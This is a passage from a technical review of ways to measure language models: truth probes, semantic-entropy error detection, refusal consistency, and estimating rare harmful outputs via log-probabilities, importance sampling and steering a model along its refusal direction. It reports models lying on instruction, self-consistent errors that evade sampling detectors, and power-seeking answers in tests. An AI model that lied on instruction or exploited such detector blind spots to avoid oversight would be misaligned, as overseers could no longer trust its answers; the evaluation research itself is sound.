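The Apollo probe that learned from honest and dishonest instructions was partly tracking likelihood, so it would add little to log-probabilities where likelihood and truth disagree. But three of the probes separated true from false perfectly in that test, while a score based on the answer's own log-probability would have ranked the false answers higher. Hidden states can therefore contain information about truth that the answer's log-probability lacks. Von Klinski and colleagues didn't test whether P(True)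 would have recovered that information from the output.

The first four probes did badly at distinguishing truth from obedience. This is a serious weakness in a lie detector, because a model that lies on instruction is obeying, so these probes will tend to classify the lie as true.

The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and obedience tests are unsurprising because its training data included cases in which the likely, obedient answer was false. Its score of 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence because its training data included no such characters. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every test built to isolate a single cue, but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

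## Detecting errors by sampling when every sample agrees

An outsider who can see neither log-probabilities nor hidden states can still ask a model the same question ten times. If the answers contradict each other, some must be wrong, and the model probably hasn't learned the fact. Detectors based on this idea work well when a model's errors vary between samples, but they miss errors that the model repeats every time. Several studies suggest that post-training makes a model's answers more uniform.

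### Semantic entropy

The best-known detector of this kind uses the entropy over meanings that Kuhn and colleagues illustrated with the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to look for "confabulations", which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one try and KRAS G12D on the next, depending only on the random seed.

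They first sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. A second model then compares each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other, the new one joins the group, and if it matches no group, it starts its own. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and calculate the entropy. Someone without log-probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. If nⱼ of M answers fall into group j,

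semantic entropy = −Σⱼ (nⱼ/M) ln(nⱼ/M)

Suppose ten answers split into groups of six, three and one. The terms for the three groups are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten answers with one meaning give −1 × ln 1, which is 0. This is true whether all ten answers are "Canberra", all ten are "Sydney" or all ten are refusals, because the formula uses only the group sizes.

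Semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The entropy of the exact strings scored 0.691, the model's own P(True) 0.698 and a probe on the final hidden state 0.687. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses log-probabilities, so an outsider can detect these errors nearly as well without them.

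The grouping step can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the answers formed two groups and the method flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model has learned from bad data, lies told for a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. Others who recommend semantic entropy don't always mention this restriction. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* treats agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy, and proposes the method as a safety gate in clinical work. Agreement makes an answer to an ordinary trivia question more likely to be right, but a gate like this would let through every error that the model repeats across samples.

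### Liu's experiments on TruthfulQA

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often all the samples agree. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-14B answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, in at most 40 tokens. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions, or on 79% with a looser way of grouping them.

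On the 40% of questions where all ten samples fell into a single group, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.500, while the average token entropy of a single greedy answer scored 0.603. Semantic entropy is 0 for every one of these questions, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so its score had to be 0.500. Token entropy can still rank the questions because their token probabilities can differ even when all ten answers match. Adding a few more samples makes little difference, since going from three to ten lowered the share of single-group questions only from 46% to 40%.

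The measured score of 0.603 is weak, since it means that a wrong answer has higher token entropy than a right one only about 60% of the time. The group has only about 316 questions, so chance alone could probably move the figure by about 0.06 in either direction. In another of Liu's experiments, on all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Some of the variation between these figures comes from the labels. When Liu marked answers by their word overlap with reference answers, 25.9% counted as correct and token entropy had an AUROC of 0.571. When a small Llama model judged them instead, 54.6% counted as correct and the AUROC rose to 0.599. The judge's labels matched those based on TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of the cases Liu could check, a Cohen's kappa of 0.487, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random labelling errors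 would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so the true value could be higher. But if the judge tends to mark fluent answers correct, and those answers also have low entropy, the true value could be lower.

When all the sampled answers form one group, entropy over groups can't detect errors, but some other comparisons between samples still can. Liu concludes that any method based on sampling fails in this case. However, one method in the same experiment measured how similar a greedy answer was to five sampled ones, on a continuous scale. Over all 790 questions it scored 0.588, which Liu could not distinguish statistically from token entropy's 0.599, while semantic entropy scored 0.548. The samples therefore contained some information that semantic entropy lost by grouping them.

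### What counts as the same answer

Liu's main method doesn't compare meanings. It breaks each answer into overlapping pairs of characters and calculates

J = pairs found in both answers / pairs found in either answer

If J is at least 0.4, the two answers go into the same group. "The target is KRAS G12C" and "The target is KRAS G12D" share 21 of 23 pairs, so J is 0.91. Ten samples divided between these two sentences would form one group with an entropy of 0, although the sentences contradict each other. The looser method compares embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent an answer's meaning. Liu also tried the two-way implication test that Farquhar and colleagues use.

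On the same first 200 questions, the three methods gave very different results.

| Grouping method | Questions with one group |
|---|---|
| Two-way implication, three model sizes | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Shared character pairs | 28.5% |
| Embeddings | 71.5% |

Liu calls the character method the most conservative of the measures, but the implication test found far fewer single-group questions. Liu argues that implication is too strict for longer responses, which may give the same answer with different supporting details. The launch-date example shows that this happens. Even so, when Liu checked 30 questions for which embeddings had found a single group, only 19% of the pairs of responses implied each other.

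The implication results also raise a problem for Liu's explanation of why sampling failed. When answers were grouped by implication, more than 90% of the questions had at least two groups, yet semantic entropy still scored only between 0.501 and 0.512. Since the answers differed on most questions, identical answers can't be the main reason for the failure. TruthfulQA itself may be a better explanation, because its questions invite popular misconceptions, which Farquhar and colleagues never expected their method to catch.

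The single-group share also depends on the 40-token limit. Measured by character pairs on 50 questions, it fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 8% at 200. Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, Liu reports one group on 1.0% of 200 questions at a threshold of 0.4, but on 63.3% of 30 questions at 0.6, a stricter threshold that should lower the share. The share rises with stricter thresholds in the main text but falls in the appendix, and only a fall makes sense. The safest conclusion is that Qwen3-14B often repeats itself on these questions, though how often depends mostly on how repetition is defined.

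### Which stage of training reduces variety

Liu's clearest result compares Qwen3-14B before and after post-training. The base model's samples formed a single group on 1.0% of the 200 questions, and the post-trained model's did on 28.5%. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58, and the average semantic entropy fell from 2.16 nats to 0.83. Both versions used the same 4-bit number format, so compression can't explain the difference. Since the comparison relied on character pairs, some of the drop may reflect more uniform wording rather than more uniform answers.

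Liu attributes the loss mainly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training stage that uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The evidence comes from Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B with public checkpoints. The single-group share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and 4.0% after DPO, or zero, three and eight of 200 questions. Even if the eight questions include the earlier three, a standard paired test on the five new cases gives a p-value of 0.06. The average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so by this measure DPO contributed no more than supervised fine-tuning.

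Preference training doesn't necessarily make answers uniform. A second set of checkpoints, Tulu 3, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with a different recipe. Its sampled answers all fell into a single group on only 0.5% of questions, and the average number of groups rose from 9.02 to 9.31 after the later stages.

Liu also argues that token entropy still works after DPO because DPO leaves much of it intact while answer diversity collapses. The averages for the Zephyr models don't show answers losing more variety than tokens. Token entropy fell from 1.175 nats to 0.776, which is 66% of its original value, while semantic entropy fell from 2.17 to 1.90, which is 87%. The fall in semantic entropy may be understated, though, because ten samples can't give more than 2.30 nats.

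A larger study of training stages suggests that the data is the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through the same three stages. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

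| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Think version was trained to imitate the reasoning of only two other models, and lost most of its diversity at once. The Instruct version learned from a wider mix of sources and lost more during DPO. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version and regained some diversity before losing it again. But both versions ended up with about a third of the original diversity, so the order of the losses seems to matter less than Liu's account suggests.

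Less variety isn't always a defect, because a model's samples also agree more often when it stops making mistakes. On mathematical problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that between 57% and 64% of the loss of variety remained when they compared only correct outputs, so the rest came from removing errors. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, choosing the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single greedy answer in every model, and the most common answer was often the misconception.

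### Whether agreement matches accuracy

Error detection depends on whether a model that agrees with itself 90% of the time is right 90% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models of every size were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

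Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the pretraining loss. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, roughly how its answers will be distributed. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning use different losses, which needn't penalise overconfidence.

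In a set of Mistral models closely related to Liu's, the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one trained with DPO. This supports part of Liu's conclusion, because preference training can make agreement misleading even when it removes little variety. The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before it answers, because the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, though it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

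### Repeated errors in larger models

Liu's models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are likely to have. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors in post-trained Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if a greedy answer and 15 sampled ones all had the same wrong meaning according to the two-way implication test. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

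This makes sampling less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and on ten of those it gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Sampling can then detect at most 20 of the errors. If a larger model gets only those ten questions wrong, again with the same answer in every sample, sampling detects none of its errors.

Tan and colleagues also compared four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

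| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on hidden states, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did very well on the errors it was designed for, but it often scored below 0.5 on repeated errors. Correct answers sometimes vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy than an error that is always the same. Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their consistency, so semantic entropy was almost certain to score badly, and the results for the other detectors are more informative. Average log-probability was sometimes no better than guessing, which weakens Liu's suggestion that token-level measures can detect the errors semantic entropy misses. Probes also lost accuracy but still gave a useful signal,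 though they had an advantage because Tan and colleagues trained them on labelled errors of the same kind.

A second model can provide some of the missing information. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on Llama 70B reached 0.874 on repeated errors, compared with 0.825 for a probe on the Qwen model itself. An outsider could do this for a closed model using only its text. The improvement probably comes from facts stored in the larger model, so it wouldn't reveal what the first model had computed.

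### Agreement and refusals

If all ten replies agree in a safety test, the model's output is stable under those settings. But agreement can't distinguish a right answer from a learned misconception or a lie the model was instructed to tell. For example, repeated sampling would have shown near-perfect agreement in the models that von Klinski and colleagues told to answer falsely.

Similarly, ten refusals could result from a representation of harm or from a single alarming word, as with Kim and Kim's harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 18 leading models on biology prompts, reports that nearly all strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. It interprets this as a sign of a few fixed templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. That is possible, but a model could also reason about each case and then reply with the same template. Refusals can also distort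 measures of factual uncertainty. Liu did not filter them out and notes that they could inflate the single-group share in commercial models.

Sampling is more useful when the replies differ. Researchers can group replies by what the model did, using labels like Larsen's. Llama 3.1 8B gave ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones to one request for a copyrighted passage. The entropy over those labels is 1.00 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. Researchers could learn very little about the model's usual behaviour from a single reply to this request.

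How often this happens depends on the temperature. The table shows the percentage of Larsen's 876 harmful prompts that received more than one label across five random seeds.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

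Many of these changes are small. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. If partial answers count as refusals, the average falls to 11.4%, so over half of the unstable prompts never produced full compliance. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the partial answers contain. *RefusalBench* found partial compliance in nine of its 18 models, which labeling each response as either a refusal or an answer would have missed.

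The judge adds some instability. For 154 prompts, Qwen2.5 gave the same reply with all five seeds at a temperature of 0, but the judge labelled those identical replies inconsistently for nine of the prompts. When Larsen kept only the replies on which two judges agreed, the share of unstable prompts fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models both judges had labelled. Most of the variation therefore doesn't depend on disputed labels. Greedy decoding doesn't remove the variation either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses repeated exactly between runs, though the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

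Larsen reports that models respond less consistently to requests they are more likely to answer, with correlations between stability and compliance ranging from −0.47 to −0.70. Part of this correlation follows from the scoring, because most of the prompts drew mainly refusals and any compliance therefore lowers the stability score. The gap between copyright and self-harm requests is better evidence that the instability is concentrated in borderline cases.

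For Llama at a temperature of 1, one reply matched the majority of five 90.3% of the time, and three replies did so 94.8% of the time. At a temperature of 0, one reply did so 98.7% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the replies being tested also count towards the majority. All four models were small, and larger ones may be more or less stable.

With reasoning models, sampling also captures the variation between chains of reasoning, which log-probabilities measured after a single chain leave out.

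On 68% of the prompts, all 20 of Llama's replies received the same label. Sampling gives each of these prompts an entropy of 0, so it can't rank them by how firmly the model refuses, but the log-probabilities of refusal phrases often can.

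## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

A model that refuses a request 20 times out of 20 might still comply once in a million tries. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this, but it would happen in a service that handled such requests at large scale. Log-probabilities have their clearest advantage over sampled text here, because a researcher can use them to calculate the probability of a reply the model has never produced.

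### The cost of sampling

Suppose that each reply shows some behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If p is one in a million, a researcher needs about 3 million replies. The formula also works in reverse: if n replies contain no example, the researcher can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

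Estimating a rate takes more samples than seeing one example. The standard error of a rate measured on n replies is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Estimating a rate of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 replies (0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). Estimating a rate of one in a million with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100 million.

Scoring a chosen reply takes much less compute than sampling. A model computes a next-token distribution at every position in a text it reads, so a single pass over the prompt and the reply gives the log-probability of every token in the reply. These add up to the log-probability of the whole reply. If the reply has ten tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, the sum is 10 × ln 0.25 = −13.9, which corresponds to a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in a million. One pass replaces millions of samples and has no sampling error, but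 the result applies only to that exact string after that exact prompt.

### Forecasts from small test sets

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used scores like these to predict how a model's worst failures grow with the number of queries it receives. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and wrote one sentence for each that revealed a key piece of information about it. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful then wrote 100,000 queries per substance meant to elicit that information. For each query, the researchers computed the probability that the model under test would reply with that substance's sentence.

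A larger set of queries will usually contain a more dangerous one. To predict how much more dangerous, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this for a broad class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

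Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁹ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. These mark roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1%. From the first to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. A line through both points predicts that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the highest probability would be about 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries and 0.002 among 100,000.

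The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, along with those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method gave too low a forecast 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. This difference matters because a low forecast is falsely reassuring.

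They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under up to 90,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.05, but answers to such questions may not match what a model does in a real task.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

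The forecast can be wrong because the tail curves away from the line, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model comply half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about ten. The line then describes only the other prompts, so fitting it differently would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main test settings, but only a developer could do it.

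### Harmful replies in other words

The probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of the behaviour it represents. If a model could give away the same secret in 10,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, it would give the secret away 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a behaviour directly by sampling at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and looking for a keyword anywhere in the reply. The highest probabilities often still followed a line, and forecasts of the highest one had an average error of 0.17. But this method required sampling at least a million replies, which scoring a fixed output avoids.

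One way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply is to add up the probabilities of many harmful strings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. Two different branches can't both occur, so the probabilities of all the harmful branches found so far add up to a guaranteed lower bound. The search chooses which branches to try by using a direction in hidden-state space that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still valid.

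One test used a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with sampling restricted to the ten most likely tokens. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of one. The tree search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, five orders of magnitude below the upper bound. The test counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three ingredient names, so the lower bound, though exact, applies only to the probability that one of those names appears. One reply that met this criterion mistakenly listed the explosive itself, under another name, among its ingredients.

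*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes a similar lower bound on the probability of near-copies of one chosen text. This method suits memorised passages better than dangerous advice because memorised passages have a fixed original.

Importance sampling estimates the whole probability without requiring anyone to name a string. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model along its refusal direction to get an unsafe version, sample k replies from that version, and correct for the change:

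estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model calls reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe one. If 30% of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003. The method uses hidden states to make harmful replies easy to find and log-probabilities to weight them. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

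They also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Across the 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For OLMo-3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Numbers like these depend heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 10,000 harmless ones. OLMo-3's result suggests that this judge did better, because even if every OLMo-3 reply it flagged was harmless, its error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, errors couldn't account for most of Llama's 74.0%, unless Llama's refusals are easier to misjudge than OLMo-3's. But for behaviour rarer than one in 50,000, the judge's mistakes could outnumber the real cases.

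Small changes in the wording of a request had large effects on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 0.19 chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases. Drawing 10,000 samples can't confirm the smaller figure, because even if none were harmful, they would show only that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate could easily be too low, since the method misses any kind of harmful reply that the original model sometimes writes but the unsafe version almost never does. However, the jump to 0.19 is far too large for this error to explain, so the probability for a single query is a poor guide to how the model handles a topic.

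### Longer outputs

The weight p/q is a product over all the tokens in a reply, which makes it unstable for long replies. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 20,000 over 500 tokens. A few replies with very large weights can then dominate the average, or the sample can miss them, which makes the estimate far too low.

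In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) deal with this by training the altered model. Their method raises the probability of the rare event but penalises departures from the original model, and it strengthens the penalty when the weights become unstable. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, such as the appearance of certain tokens, for which they could establish the true probability independently. For events of this kind with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude.

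Yang and colleagues want to apply this method to agents, which run code and use other software over many steps. Researchers can't score a single string for an agent, because it could delete a database with many different commands, at any point in a run, after reading any number of files. They would have to define the event as a yes-or-no test on the whole run. The agent's token probabilities cover only part of that run, because other programs and people write the rest. The experiments used only text and two small models (the larger has 2.6 billion parameters), so they don't yet show that the method works for agents.

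Other researchers sample without building an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general framework for finding rare outputs and estimating their probability. Yang and colleagues tried its method, which makes a chain of random changes to a completed text, but never found events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift their sampling budget to the partial replies that seem most likely to turn harmful. An outsider might be able to use this method through an interface that continues a partial reply.

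### Rare inputs

Sometimes the reply to a dangerous prompt is predictable, but such prompts are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using greedy decoding so all the randomness came from the input. They drew random token sequences of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top choice. The models had one, two or four layers. The researchers ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs to get the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

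Two of the methods use gradients to find which input tokens would raise the target's logit, sample those tokens more often, and correct for this with importance weights. Another method models the last hidden state instead of searching for inputs. It records this state for 65,536 random inputs, splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs, and combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states for which the target token has the highest logit.

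The search methods were the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely more accurate than a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see promise in modelling hidden states, because a search fails if the triggering input is too hard to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular password.

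Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this is already a problem on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no triggering input and returned zero. The original comparison hid these failures because it first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

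Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many artificial hidden states, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method did as well as recombination or better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor would probably prefer overestimates, unless they caused so many false alarms that the estimates became useless.

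An outsider could in principle learn enough about the last hidden state from full log-probabilities to use the recombination method, but not from a top-20 list. The method also predicts only one token, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token.

### The same text under different models

Scoring can also show how training has changed a model, if we compare the probability that each version gives to the same text. Betley et al. (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful replies on unrelated subjects. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it anything new, so the model reverts towards the base model.

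Giordani measured the probability that three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to a reply beginning "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The base and insecure-code versions gave it similar probabilities, and the instruction-tuned version gave it a much lower one. Harmless text showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that safety training was added and then lost. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole reply, over 400 examples from each dataset.

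| Replies scored | Base | Instruction-tuned | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (Toxic) | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Subtly offensive replies (Implicit Toxic) | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |

The total was 30% smaller for the insecure-code version than for the instruction-tuned version on compliance with harmful requests, and 34% smaller on ordinary instructions. Giordani acknowledges that the harmful and harmless datasets don't differ significantly, and also relies on evidence from hidden states. The log-probabilities alone fit a simpler explanation, which is that instruction tuning gives a model its own narrow style, making text written by others less likely whatever its content, and further training loosens that style. Entropy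 also fits this explanation. On ordinary instructions, it fell from 1.98 to 1.11 with instruction tuning and rose to 1.38 after the insecure-code training.

A fairer test would score two replies to the same harmful request:

G = ln p(harmful reply) − ln p(refusal)

A shift that affected both replies equally would cancel out in G, so a rise in G would be better evidence that the model had become less safe. Giordani had refusals to the same harmful requests but didn't report their log-probabilities. Even G would only be useful for comparing models. A total log-probability of −235 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰², so no user would ever see that exact reply, and its log-probability is almost useless for estimating how often the model complies.

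### What an outsider needs

Researchers can't directly score their own string through a chat interface that reports log-probabilities only for generated tokens. If the interface lets them write the start of the reply, they can score a ten-token string in ten calls, adding one token each time. This works only if every token appears in the list of log-probabilities returned for its position, and rare harmful strings are likely to contain a token that doesn't.

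Importance sampling with a steered model requires still more access, because steering requires the model's weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only the ability to supply the start of a reply and read the output logits. Until such a method exists, outsiders studying a closed model through an ordinary chat interface have to sample, needing about 3/p replies to find a single example.

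## Which providers expose log-probabilities, and what outside researchers lose without them

Most experiments on log-probabilities use open models, because anyone with the hardware can compute every output probability. The closed models that most people use are harder to measure, and OpenAI and Google return less log-probability data for their newer models than they did for their 2025 models.

### Provider by provider

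OpenAI ties log-probabilities to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they don't return log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. The GPT-6 rule very likely applies to GPT-6.2 as well, in which case those two models don't return log-probabilities either.

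In late November 2026, OpenAI's general reference page, *Create chat completion*, still listed parameters for log-probabilities, with up to 20 alternatives per token. The page covers the whole interface and warns that support depends on the model, so a developer could easily assume wrongly that a particular model returns them. Its sample reply from GPT-6.2 Astra has an empty log-probability field, but the sample request didn't ask for log-probabilities, so the example doesn't show whether the model supports them.

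Sources disagree about whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities for the GPT-5 family. An article on reliability that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum* states that OpenAI no longer does. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. All four models returned a value for the generated token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives in a later test. For the original GPT-5 models, one developer quoted a message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

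The O'Reilly article therefore seems right about the first GPT-5 models and wrong about some later ones, at least when reasoning is off. The server errors look more like faults than a policy, since OpenAI has a separate message for requests it doesn't allow. A researcher who saw only the errors could have concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn the feature.

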